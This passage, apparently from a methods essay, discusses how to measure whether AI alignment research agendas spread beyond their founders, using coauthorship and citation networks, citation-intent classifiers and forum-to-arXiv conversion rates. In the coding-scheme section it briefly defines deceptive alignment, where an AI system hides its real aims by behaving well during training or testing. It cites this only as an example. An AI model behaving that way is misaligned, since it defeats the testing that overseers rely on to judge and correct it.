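The keywords also introduce errors. In a test on 225 papers, they wrongly matched 41.3 percent of papers for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The language model was added to remove irrelevant papers, and its judgments closely matched those of human readers, but the choice between safety and ethics still depended on keywords. "Explainability" counts as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term, so two teams that study the same problem in different words could end up in opposite camps. Random labelling errors would make the camps look less separate, but errors that follow a team's usual vocabulary would make them look more separate, because coauthors share that vocabulary.

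A later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), used labels that don't depend on keywords. It covered 1,775 ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored the papers, almost all from their full text, on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. The model classified 95.4 percent as disengaged. About 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never referred to the other field.

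This is good evidence that the separation doesn't come only from Roytburg and Miller's keywords. But it doesn't confirm their 83.1 percent, because it measures what papers discuss instead of who writes them. The 95.4 percent is also hard to interpret without a similar figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, and it includes papers that mention the other field in passing. The scores involved a good deal of judgement. Human and model scores agreed only moderately at first, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

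Labelling by venue and laboratory can also mislead, because a paper about both fields counts as ethics if it appeared at an ethics conference. For an agenda, it is safest to fix the labels before anyone looks at the network, for example by whether a person had worked with a founder before their first paper on the agenda.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share several problems, including interpretability and the reliability of benchmarks, and that their abstracts have become more similar in wording. People can work on the same problem without writing together or discussing each other's work, so two groups that share an agenda's aims may not form a community.

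### Removing the best-connected people

Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the connections between the camps depend on a few people. They write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of bridging connections, but in their results they report this figure for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the camps. The figure was 86.4 percent with shuffled camp labels and 77.0 percent with rewired links. Most of the concentration would therefore exist whichever camp people belonged to, because a few very well-connected authors lie on many of the shortest paths, both within and between camps.

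The removal test is harder to interpret than it seems because the fall to zero in the top 1 percent's share of paths, described earlier, was probably inevitable. One percent of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so removing 100 almost certainly removed the people whose share the test was measuring.

The same problem affects the results for the top 5 percent, a group of about 228. Their share of paths fell from 88.1 to 50.8 percent after 200 removals, but it fell further in the rewired networks, from 77.0 to 18.3 percent. These figures don't support the paper's statement that connectivity decayed far faster in the real network than in the null models.

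The change in homophily is more informative, because it describes the people who remain. Homophily rose from 83.1 to 85.8 percent after 100 removals and to 90.7 percent after 400, so the best-connected authors did help link the camps. The rise is modest, though. According to the original abstract, removing a few authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation", but the abstract Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 doesn't include this claim.

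Applying the test to an agenda means removing its founders and measuring something about everyone else, such as the size of the largest group still connected by coauthorship. In the ten-paper example, removing the founders shrinks that group from seven people to three, because E and G lose their connection to C, D and F. Removing two authors chosen at random leaves a largest group of five on average. But 8 of the 66 possible pairs, including C and E, would shrink the group as much as the founders if removed. The network relies on its early members, but not only on A and B.

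A fair test should compare removing the founders with removing people who had as many coauthors, since removing anyone so well connected would disrupt the network. Random pairs include newcomers whose removal changes almost nothing, so comparing against them can make any prolific author look indispensable.

Removing the founders' papers from the citation network in the same way tests more directly whether outsiders depend on the founding work. Without P1, P2, P3 and P5, only two links remain, from P6 to P4 and from P9 to P8, and both are self-citations. P7 and P10 have no links. In the alternative version with four more citations, all six remaining papers would still be connected.

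### Which network to trust

The two networks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people. Roytburg and Miller's preference for coauthorship over noisy citations is reasonable for studying collaboration between two fields. It works less well for measuring an agenda's spread, because coauthorship can't show uptake by strangers, which matters most for independence.

*Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (Martin, Ball and colleagues, 2013) analysed more than a century of papers in the *Physical Review* journals. About 20 percent of citations were self-citations, 75 to 80 percent went to people the citing authors had never written with, and the small remainder went to earlier coauthors. The true share for coauthors is somewhat higher, because the data omit papers in other journals. Even so, a coauthorship network alone would miss most of these citations. *A small world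 of citations?* (Wallace, Larivière and Gingras, 2011) makes the same point about research groups, which may work on identical topics and cite each other without ever writing together.

Coauthorship networks also contain clusters that have little to do with a community. A paper with ten authors creates 45 links, so a community-finding algorithm may report that paper's author list as a community. Martin and colleagues found that most of the tight clustering in the network they studied came from papers with three or more authors. Two people who shared a coauthor but had not yet written together later did so only about 3.5 percent of the time.

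The objection that citations are noisy is still serious, and part of the noise comes from coauthorship. In *A network-based citation indicator of scientific performance*, Schulz, Uzzi and colleagues (2018) used a network of 4.26 million authors to measure how far researchers were from the people who cited them. In 2010, the average distance from an author to a paper citing that author was 2.5 links, versus 5.7 for papers in general. A highly cited author's own new papers had about a 90 percent chance of citing that author, and a new paper by a former coauthor had about a 10 percent chance. Self-citations, which have a distance of zero, therefore explain part of the difference in average distance.

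A well-connected founder can thus collect many citations from people nearby in the coauthorship network before any stranger notices the agenda. The simplest correction is to sort citations by distance, as Wallace and colleagues did, into self-citations, citations to coauthors, citations to coauthors of coauthors, and all others. Excluding self-citations, P1 has six citations in the example. Those from P4 and P7 come from the founders' coauthors, the one from P6 comes from a coauthor's coauthor, and those from P8, P9 and P10 come from people with no known connection to the founders.

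Another correction compares each count with what chance would produce. Wallace and colleagues calculated how often researchers would cite their coauthors if they chose references at random. In biochemistry between 1986 and 1995, the actual rate was 155 times higher for coauthors and about 16 times higher for coauthors of coauthors. Coauthors usually work on the same topics, and the random choice covered a whole discipline, so these ratios don't prove favouritism. Drawing the random references only from the agenda's own corpus would remove much of the effect of shared topics, since everyone in it works on roughly the same subject.

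Schulz and colleagues correct for an author's position instead of discarding nearby citations. For each author, they find the 1,000 others with the most similar distances to newly published papers. They treat the average number of citations this group receives as the number expected from position alone. A founder with 90 citations in a year would stand out much less if people in similar positions averaged 80 than if they averaged 20.

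Schulz and colleagues object to simply discounting citations from researchers close to the cited scientist in the network, because good work can itself attract collaborators and improve a scientist's position there. Their argument is strong for judging a scientist's performance, but it matters less for measuring an agenda's independence, because a founder's coauthor is still connected to the founder even when they have excellent reasons to cite the agenda.

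## Telling use from mention in citations

Sorting citations by the citing authors' distance from the founders doesn't show whether those authors used the agenda. A citation is a use when the citing work builds on, applies or tests the cited idea, and a mention when the work only refers to the idea. Introductions and related-work sections contain many mentions, so a citation count overstates uptake.

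The evidence for a community is also weaker if some of the citations are only mentions. In the alternative version of the ten-paper example, four citations connect outsiders' papers to earlier work by other outsiders, and two of the four are in P10. If P10 lists P6 and P8 only as related work, half of that evidence disappears, although the citation graph stays the same.

### How many citations reflect influence

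Authors have many reasons to cite work that didn't influence them. Bao and Teplitskiy (2023) call such citations rhetorical in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*. Authors may use them to give readers context, set the new work apart from older work, borrow the authority of a well-known name or satisfy a reviewer who demanded them. Authors can also cite a paper without having read it closely. Bao and Teplitskiy mention a study of citations in psychology in which 9.5 percent of the sampled citations mischaracterised the cited paper.

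Mentions still have some value. In Bao and Teplitskiy's simulation of a scientific community, rhetorical citing spread attention beyond a few leading papers and made it easier for new ideas to displace old ones. A mention can bring an agenda new readers, but it isn't evidence that anyone has adopted the agenda.

In a classic 1975 study, Moravcsik and Murugesan classified 575 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics. They judged 40 percent perfunctory and 33 percent redundant, according to *A Meta-analysis of Semantic Classification of Citations* (Kunnath, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2021). A perfunctory reference only acknowledges that other work exists in the area, and a redundant one repeats a point that other references already support.

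Later studies measured what share of citations were influential. Pride and Knoth (2017), in *Incidental or influential?*, compared three that relied on human judges and gave their shares as 10.3, 14.3 and 17.9 percent. In the study listed at 14.3 percent, two experts labelled 465 pairs of citing and cited papers in computational linguistics. They counted a citation as influential only if the citing paper used or extended the earlier work. This was true of 69 pairs, or 14.8 percent, slightly more than the figure Pride and Knoth give. The 10.3 percent figure comes from *Measuring academic influence* (2015), for which researchers labelled the references in their own papers.

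Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger survey for *Status drives how we cite*, asking 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced the research choices in a paper. The answers covered 17,154 references. For 54 percent of them, the influence was minor or very minor, such as a sentence added to the discussion.

The remaining 46 percent is far above the 10 to 18 percent in the earlier studies, probably because the survey set a lower threshold for influence. Its "moderate" category includes references that prompted one additional analysis. When Teplitskiy and colleagues counted only major influence, such as the choice of a theory or method, their model predicted that 6.2 percent of references with a single citation would qualify, and 20.6 percent of those with 10,000.

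A larger share of a highly cited paper's citations is therefore influential. If a founding paper has 1,000 citations, counting a flat 10 percent as influential would give 100, but the survey's predicted share of 15.6 percent would give about 156. The flat 10 percent would overstate the number of influential citations for an outsider's paper with only a few citations.

Part of this advantage comes from status. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some respondents how often other papers had cited a reference and hid the number from others. Seeing the number lowered respondents' opinion of papers in the less-cited half. So a good result by an outsider may go unused partly because few people have cited it.

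Researchers can also cite a founding paper as historical background. Kunnath and colleagues describe a 1978 study of 23 highly cited physics and chemistry papers published before 1930. It found that nearly 40 percent of the citations were for historical background. An agenda's founding paper could likewise gain citations for years after people stopped working on the agenda.

### Citing an AI model and using one

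The closest large measurement of use and mention concerns AI models instead of ideas. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, studied 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They collected 522,248 papers that cite these models and sorted the citations into three classes:

- **Background:** the authors only discuss the model.
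- **Use:** they run the model unchanged, for example to classify documents.
- **Customisation:** they train the model further for their own purpose.

Trišović and colleagues count both use and customisation as adoption. Over five years, citation counts overstated adoption by 160 percent, so only about 38 percent of the citing papers had adopted a model. In a follow-up on 62 language models, *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) classified 22,504 of 108,514 citing papers (21 percent) as adopters. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since image models accounted for 62 percent of adoption in the first study and the follow-up covered only language models.

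These rates may not apply to alignment agendas. Authors who run a model normally have to name it, because readers need to know how they got their results. An idea can change which question a team asks, or persuade the team to drop an approach, without the team mentioning it in a paper. Running a model may also take a few lines of code, while work on an agenda can take months of study. Both differences would make the measured share of uses lower for an agenda than for a model.

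But famous models also receive passing mentions from researchers in every field. A small agenda is unlikely to appear in the introduction of a chemistry paper, so the people who cite it may be more likely to work on it. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Anyone measuring an agenda's uptake should therefore take a sample of that agenda's own citations and estimate what share of them are uses.

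### A coding scheme for agendas

The degrees of uptake described earlier can serve as labels for citations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides examples of the two lowest. It proposes stricter standards of evidence for alignment research and cites a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its real aims by behaving well during training or testing. The table's other examples come from outside alignment research.

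| Label | What the citing authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Refer to the idea without relying on it | Navaie: "Evidence for such adversarial/deceptive dynamics includes work on deceptive alignment" |
| Applies | Use the idea unchanged to reach a result or conclusion | Navaie: "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment" |
| Extends | Add to the work or alter it | Trišović and colleagues: "we build on a set first gathered by Epoch AI" |
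| Tests | Check whether a result holds | Pride and Knoth: "confirms the earlier findings" |
| Refutes | Present evidence against a result or claim | Pride and Knoth: "Contrary to the work of Valenzuela et al." |

The boundary between mentioning and applying an agenda depends on the kind of agenda. Navaie lists deceptive alignment among several related findings in the first sentence, then uses the idea in the second to argue that passing a test may not be reassuring. A strict coder might count both as mentions, because Navaie ran no experiment. For an agenda that offers a method, such as debate, it makes sense to require that the authors used the method. For a conceptual agenda, reasoning with the concept may be the only way to apply it.

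The example of extension is clearer. Trišović and colleagues started with 2,100 AI systems catalogued by the research group Epoch AI, removed those that didn't fit their definition and added missing details such as size and availability.

Valenzuela and colleagues tested 12 clues to whether a citation is influential and ranked the similarity between the citing and cited papers' abstracts last. Pride and Knoth cite this result with the words "Contrary to", but the two studies disagree less than that suggests. Pride and Knoth got the same score for abstract similarity on the original measure. They then used a different measure, the correlation with the experts' labels, and similarity came first among the three clues they tested. A coder who read only the citing sentence would not know that the scores matched on the original measure.

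Refutations may also be hard to spot because authors soften them. Kunnath and colleagues note that some hide criticism behind exaggerated praise. In one set of 2,829 citations they review, only 3.1 percent pointed out a weakness in the cited work and 1.0 percent made an unfavourable comparison.

Authors often cite the same work several times, perhaps in the introduction and again when describing their method. Coders should therefore record every label that applies, classify the paper by the most demanding one, and count refutations separately. Two coders should label the same sample independently, as when deciding which papers belong in the corpus. Kunnath and colleagues report that agreement falls substantially when a scheme has many fine distinctions, so the coders should also report how often they agree on the simpler choice between use and mention.

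### Labels from a language model

One person can read every paper that cites a small agenda, but not the thousands that may cite a large one. A language model can label those as follows:

1. A program finds each citation in the full text and copies the sentences around it.
2. The language model receives this passage with a definition of each label, and chooses one.
3. The program combines the labels from all the passages in a paper.
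4. People label a random sample by hand to measure how often the model is wrong.

Extracting citations from PDF files can introduce errors before the model receives any text. Pride and Knoth checked two extraction programs against a manual count of the citations in ten papers. The better program matched the manual count for only four of them.

In the second step, Trišović and colleagues told the language model to pretend to be the author of the passage and label the cited model as only referred to, used unchanged or trained further. They tried several methods, including one that supplied the whole paper, and got the best results by giving three sentences of context to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

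Trišović used the same method in the follow-up and checked it against hand-labelled sentences. The classifier found 57.6 percent of the sentences in which authors had adopted a model (its recall) and wrongly flagged 6.0 percent of the other sentences (its false-positive rate).

Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested what such classifiers rely on. They gave eight language models different information about the same citations, drawn from two existing collections with expert or crowdsourced labels. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, an F1 score combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are right. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores across all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

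All eight models did worse without the citing sentence, even when they had the abstracts of both papers, and author lists alone gave scores of only 0.09 to 0.35. Adding abstracts and author lists to the sentence did not consistently help and sometimes lowered scores. This method therefore can't reliably separate uses from mentions in a database that has only titles, abstracts and references.

Bezerra and Amancio found no sign that models recognise a famous founding paper and guess from its reputation. When the models had no citing sentence, they were no more accurate about highly cited papers than about others.

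Defining each label in the prompt raised the scores of the two models tested this way by 0.095 and 0.028. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no more accurate and took 22 to 653 times as long. Smaller classifiers trained on labelled examples scored 0.70 and 0.85 on the two collections, compared with 0.62 and 0.76 for the best prompts, but most agendas have too few labelled citations to train one. The largest of the eight models had only about 20 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better.

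### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If people have measured a classifier's errors, they can correct its count. Let *t* be the true share of citing papers that use the agenda, *a* the classifier's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The classifier correctly flags a fraction *a* of the uses and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the mentions, so the observed share *q* is

*q* = *at* + *f*(1 − *t*).

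Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*q* − *f*)/(*a* − *f*).

Suppose the classifier flags 25 of 100 papers as uses, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The Rogan–Gladen adjustment then gives a true share of (0.25 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 21 percent. The classifier flagged about 17 of the 21 uses and 8 of the 79 mentions.

The correction can also raise the count. If each of the 100 papers cited the agenda in one sentence and the classifier had the error rates Trišović measured, the same 25 flagged papers would imply about 37 uses, because the classifier would have missed many uses.

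The accuracy of the estimate depends on how precisely the error rates are measured. Suppose the false-positive rate of 0.1 comes from 50 hand-labelled mentions, of which the classifier wrongly flagged five. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 4 to 21 percent. With sensitivity fixed at 0.8, the estimated share of uses could be anywhere from 6 to 27 percent. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters less here. If sensitivity was measured on 50 hand-labelled uses, its interval would give estimates from 19 to 26 percent. When uses are rare, labelling more mentions therefore helps more than labelling more uses.

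Error rates for sentences can't be used directly in a formula for papers. A paper counts as an adopter if the classifier flags any of its citing sentences, so each additional sentence adds another chance of a false positive. If errors are independent and 6 percent of background sentences are wrongly flagged, a paper with one such sentence has a 6 percent chance of being misclassified, rising to 27 percent with five sentences and 46 percent with ten.

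Additional sentences, however, reduce missed uses. A classifier that finds 57.6 percent of adopting sentences would miss 42 percent of papers with one such sentence, but only about 8 percent of papers with three.

Trišović and colleagues corrected for false positives by estimating separate error rates for papers with different numbers of citing sentences. Without this correction, the classifier's labels would have overstated adoption by 22 percent and customisation by 124 percent. They didn't correct for missed papers, partly because adopting papers averaged 2.9 adopting sentences and the classifier would rarely miss them all. That argument is weaker for an alignment agenda if authors reveal their use of it in only one sentence.

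Customisation was overstated more because it was rarer, so false positives from the many other papers more easily outnumbered the real cases. Refutations of an agenda would have the same problem. If 2 of 100 citing papers refute the agenda and the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it will flag about five false refutations along with the two real ones. Someone should therefore read every paper that the classifier labels as a refutation.

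### Citations written by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to help write their papers, which may change what a citation reveals about its author. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and having six language models fill each gap with a new sentence and suitable references. The models saw the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year.

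Another model labelled both the original sentences and the replacements. It classed 19 percent of the human-written citations as contrasting with or disputing the cited work, compared with 10.7 to 17.2 percent of the models' citations. The models replaced contrasting sentences with supporting ones 12.5 to 31.1 percent of the time, and supporting sentences with contrasting ones much less often.

If authors keep such sentences, an agenda will appear to have fewer critics than it has. The effect on refutations is less clear, because Liu and colleagues' contrasting category also includes ordinary comparisons with a competing method.

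The models also chose older and more popular papers than people did. For citations of the same type, the papers they cited had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those chosen by people. This would favour an agenda's founding paper over newer work by outsiders, making a citation graph look more like a star.

Human authors often cited people close to them in the coauthorship network, while the language models chose more distant authors. A citation from a stranger is weaker evidence of independent uptake if a language model suggested it and the stranger never read the paper.

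These results come from an experiment, so they don't show how much published citations have changed. Authors who use a language model normally give it more context than one sentence on either side of a gap, and can reject what it writes. Many of the suggested references may not have existed. Liu and colleagues could match only 39.5 to 81.9 percent of them to a database, depending on the model, compared with 86.7 percent of the human authors' references. Still, a recent rise in mentions of a founding paper is weaker evidence of interest than the same rise would have been before language models became common. A description of an experiment that the citing authors ran is harder to produce by accident than a mention.

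### Uptake without citation

The opposite error is to miss people who use an idea but no longer cite it because it has become common knowledge. The sociologist Robert Merton called this obliteration by incorporation.

Trišović warns that researchers may stop citing a language model once it becomes a standard part of their software. In the follow-up's data, adoption of a typical model rose for about three and a half years after release and then fell. Part of the fall could come from people who still used the model without citing it. Trišović expects this to affect older, established models most, which would make their useful lives look shorter than they were. A decline in citations to an agenda could likewise mean that the agenda is fading or that it has become routine.

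Use can also go unrecorded in a paper that does cite the work. Kunnath and colleagues point out that authors often cite a method once and then refer to it only by name. If a paper cites the method in its introduction and describes the experiment ten pages later, a classifier that reads three sentences around the citation will record a mention. Searching the rest of the paper for the method's name can catch such cases.

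To find papers that use the agenda's ideas without citing the founding work, one can search full texts for its distinctive terms and read the results. The share of all papers using the ideas that cite the founding work then shows how much a citation count misses. Suppose 40 papers use a method in one year and 36 of them cite its source, while five years later 100 papers use it and 50 cite the source. Citations have risen by 39 percent, while use has risen by 150 percent.

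A search for uncited uptake misses people who have renamed the idea, and it may include some who arrived at it independently. A paper may also cite later work on the same agenda instead of the founding paper, so checking its whole reference list helps avoid miscounting it as uncited uptake.

### Independent replication

A citation is the strongest sign of uptake when it comes from a replication by people outside the founders' circle, because they almost certainly used the idea.

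A replication is a stronger test when it uses new data. Pride and Knoth tested Valenzuela and colleagues' results on 415 of the original 465 pairs of papers, so any mistakes in the experts' labels would have affected both studies. They also used different papers, labelled by different people, to confirm a finding from *Measuring academic influence* that a work is more likely to have influenced a paper that cites it many times. The correlation was 0.33 in the earlier study and 0.28 in theirs. For an alignment agenda, the equivalent would be to repeat an experiment with new questions, other AI models or different human judges.

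In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of independent verification. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about safety evaluation and deliberate attempts to make systems fail, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack study of its own central claim.

This measures only whether a claim had been checked before publication. A paper that reports a new result can seldom cite a replication of it, because nobody else has had time to attempt one. To find later replications, one has to search the papers that cite the original for teams that repeated its experiment.

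The sample is also very small, at ten papers. The 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could have independent verification, though Navaie considers the interval enough to show that it can't be common. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), so lowering it to 5 percent would take 73 papers without a single case. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. The full study, already under way, will have two coders and at least 30 papers.

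## From forum posts to arXiv papers

Counting citations, uses and replications works only for writing that citation databases cover, and they cover few forum posts. People can discuss an agenda that began on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum for years before any database includes a paper about it. A forum-to-arXiv transition, or conversion, occurs when work first published as a forum post later appears on arXiv.

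### Why databases miss forum posts

Alignment researchers post on forums first partly for speed and partly because a post can contain a definition, a conjecture or an unfinished argument that nobody would submit as a paper. Readers can object in the comments while the author is still working on the idea. LessWrong hosts posts on many subjects. The Alignment Forum is a smaller, curated site whose posts also appear on LessWrong.

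Google Scholar looks for pages laid out as scholarly articles, so a forum post normally has no full entry there. If papers cite the post, it may appear as a reference with no link to the text. Other catalogues rely heavily on DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers and arXiv assign to papers, and forum posts don't have them. Links from one post to another don't count as citations, so fifty posts could build on an idea without raising its citation count above zero.

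Turning a forum post into an arXiv paper can lead other papers to cite it. Scott Garrabrant wrote a post classifying the ways a measure stops working once people aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. David Manheim worked with Garrabrant to turn it into an arXiv paper, which other papers cited 7 times in its first year and about 50 times after that. But Google had not yet recorded any citations of two other papers that Manheim had helped put on arXiv the year before, so a recently converted post may still look like an idea nobody has noticed.

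### The two platforms in 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) compared 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum with 707 from arXiv in *Understanding AI alignment research*, also titled *Researching Alignment Research*. Their forum data is from March 2022. Yearly output had grown from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400. Most researchers had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60.

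The team used a language model to turn each title and abstract into an embedding. Posts often have no abstract, so the team used their first few paragraphs instead. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five clusters, and the team chose a name for each after looking at its main authors and most common words.

| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Main platform | Five most prolific authors' share |
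|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv | 29% |
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Forum | 45% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output | 593 | arXiv | 13% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Forum | 18% |
| Value alignment | Understanding and learning human preferences | 670 | Forum | 25% |

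The shares in the last column come from adding up the published counts for each cluster's top five authors. They are upper limits, because an article written by two of the five is counted twice. The cluster sizes are also uncertain, since they add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two sources contain.

Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a corpus built from arXiv alone would miss more of a theoretical agenda than of an applied one. Differences in writing style could explain part of this division. The embeddings of posts and preprints tended to fall in different regions, and clustering them may separate texts by formality as well as by subject.

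Kirchner and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers shared the output with the Gini coefficient,

*G* = Σ|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|/(2*n*²*x̄*),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of researchers, *x*ᵢ is the number of articles by researcher *i*, *n* is the number of researchers and *x̄* is the average number of articles. If three people write 4 articles each, *G* is 0. If they write 1, 1 and 10, it is 0.5. In the foundations cluster, a few people wrote a disproportionate number of the articles. One of them, with 44 articles, used the pseudonym "Diffractor".

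This concentration fits the founder-dependence hypothesis, but the platform may explain some of it. A person can write posts much more often than papers, so a cluster made up mainly of posts will tend to look more concentrated even if just as many people care about the subject.

The number of arXiv papers also appeared to fall steeply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. The apparent fall was caused by how the team had collected the papers. They had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and extended it by hand, using two other reading lists, a newsletter and papers they happened to know. Older papers were therefore much more likely to be included than recent ones.

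To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that these cited. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that, given one paper of each kind, it scored the alignment paper higher 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The team ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a threshold. With these included, arXiv papers increased as fast as forum posts.

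The explanation for the fall is convincing, but the corrected growth rate is less so. The classifier added more than six times as many papers as the team had collected by hand, and with an AUC of 0.75 it could have made many mistakes. If it wrongly accepted a fixed percentage of all AI papers, its count would have risen simply because people were writing more AI papers.

None of these figures is the share of forum posts that became arXiv papers. Dividing 707 by 2,138 gives 33 percent, but many of the arXiv papers were never forum posts, and the team did not match posts to papers.

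### Conversion, uptake and citation

An agenda may appear on arXiv because a founder turned a post into a paper, an outsider wrote a paper on the idea, or a paper on another subject cited the post. Suppose that, in the ten-paper example, A and B first set out the agenda in a post and P1 was the paper version. P1 would make the agenda easier to find and cite, but A and B would still be the only people working on it.

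P8 is different because its authors, H and I, have no known tie to the founders and did their own work on the idea. It shows independent uptake even if they learned of the idea from P1 and never saw the post. A paper that cites the post shows independent uptake only if its authors are outside the founders' circle and use the post's ideas in their work.

Some conversions are also partly uptake. Manheim had discussed Goodhart's law with Garrabrant and written about it separately, then pushed for the paper and helped extend it to cover points on which they disagreed. Garrabrant is an author, so the paper doesn't raise the founder-free share, but counting it as only a founder's rewrite would ignore what Manheim added. Manheim also urged Issa Rice to convert a post about agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, so a cluster of conversions may reflect one person's enthusiasm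 for papers.

### Measuring conversion

The conversion rate of an agenda's posts can be measured by hand:

1. List every post that meets the agenda's inclusion rule, with its date and authors. Leave out event notices, and count a post that appears on both forums once. Check the text of early posts for unlisted coauthors, because the Alignment Forum didn't let all users add them until 2019.
2. Search arXiv for papers by the same authors, papers with similar titles and papers with similar text.
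3. Read each candidate. Decide whether it is a version of the post, separate work on the same idea or a paper that only cites the post. Discard any match in which the preprint came first, since some posts announce finished papers.
4. Record the authors and date of the first arXiv version, and note which authors are founders.
5. Calculate the share of posts converted and the delay between each post and its preprint.

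Searching arXiv directly is safer than relying on a general catalogue such as OpenAlex. Elazar and Antoniak looked up about 138,000 computer science preprints in OpenAlex and found 82 percent of them, but only 65.8 percent of those from 2025. The catalogue had not yet indexed some recent preprints, and others had lost their arXiv DOIs after publication elsewhere.

Text similarity works better for ranking possible matches between posts and papers than for accepting them automatically. A post may resemble other posts more than its own paper version, because the paper has an abstract, a formal style and a new title. If several posts become a single preprint, each counts as converted but arXiv gains only one paper, so a study should report both the share of posts converted and the number of papers.

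Recent posts without a preprint need separate treatment because their authors may still be writing the papers. Suppose an agenda has ten posts. Five are three years old, and three of those became papers, after 5, 10 and 20 months. Two are a year old and three are four months old, and none of these five has become a paper. The simple share of posts that became papers is 3 out of 10, or 30 percent.

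That figure treats the newest posts as failures. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each post only for as long as it has existed. The estimated share still unconverted at age *t* is

*S*(*t*) = ∏(1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ),

where the product runs over every age up to *t* at which a conversion happened, *d*ᵢ is the number of posts converted at that age and *n*ᵢ is the number that had reached it unconverted.

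| Age in months | Posts that reached this age unconverted | Converted | Estimated share still unconverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 71% × 2/3 = 48% |

About 52 percent of posts would therefore become papers within 20 months. This estimate is fragile because only three posts reached that age without yet becoming papers. Without the last conversion, it would be 29 percent. The posts that became papers took about 12 months on average, but this is probably an underestimate because the slowest conversions may not have happened yet.

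The same calculation works for independent uptake if the event is the first paper by an outsider instead of the founder's own preprint. Both versions assume that recent posts will fare like older ones. Changes in arXiv's rules make that doubtful, so it is worth running a separate calculation that stops in October 2025, before the first change.

### What conversion costs

Turning a post into a paper can take much longer than writing the post. Rice spent perhaps 20 hours or less writing the post about agent foundations, then logged 89 hours converting it. Manheim put in another 20 to 60 hours. Much of that time went into new text, figures and citations, which Manheim considered real improvements, but some went into adopting a scholarly style and adjusting page margins, which improved nothing. The Goodhart paper took its authors and helpers about 100 hours beyond the work on the post and the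 discussion around it.

A researcher with 28 papers on arXiv reported that submitting one usually took less than 15 minutes and had never caused a problem. That time covers only the upload of a finished paper by someone who already knows what arXiv expects.

arXiv twice rejected a post by Neel Nanda on grokking, in which a neural network that has memorised its training data later learns a general solution. Nanda first submitted a PDF of the post, which arXiv rejected as a "blog post". It then rejected a version typeset like a normal paper, although Thomas Dietterich, one of its moderators, had apparently thought well of the analysis. Another writer hired someone to convert a series on brain-like AI for arXiv, which rejected it without giving a reason. The writer then posted it on another repository, OSF, where a search limited to arXiv would miss it.

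Authors also disagree about what belongs on arXiv, and some hold work back as a result. One researcher advised colleagues not to submit a post unless it had taken more than 300 hours of work. By that standard, Rice and Manheim's paper would probably have stayed on the forum. An author who follows such a rule may think highly of an idea and still never turn it into an arXiv paper.

### arXiv's new rules

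Conceptual work has been harder to turn into arXiv papers since October 2025, when arXiv banned unpublished review and position papers in computer science. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice on arXiv's blog, such papers must first pass peer review at a journal or conference. 404 Media quoted arXiv as warning that it would probably reject papers submitted without proof of peer review. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules after a surge in papers, including hundreds of review articles a month. Elazar and Antoniak regard it as a change of policy in practice.

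Many conceptual posts survey a problem or argue for an approach, so an arXiv moderator could easily classify the paper version as a review or position paper. Authors can no longer upload such papers before a venue has peer-reviewed them, so the delay between forum post and arXiv paper now includes the months that review takes.

Until January 21, 2026, an academic email address was enough for a first submission to arXiv. Gault (2026) reports that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author. In mathematics, according to arXiv's help page *Math Endorsement*, someone may qualify automatically with an institutional email address and a paper that a coauthor has already submitted. arXiv advises everyone else to find an endorser they know personally, such as a thesis advisor, but they can also write to researchers who have written related papers.

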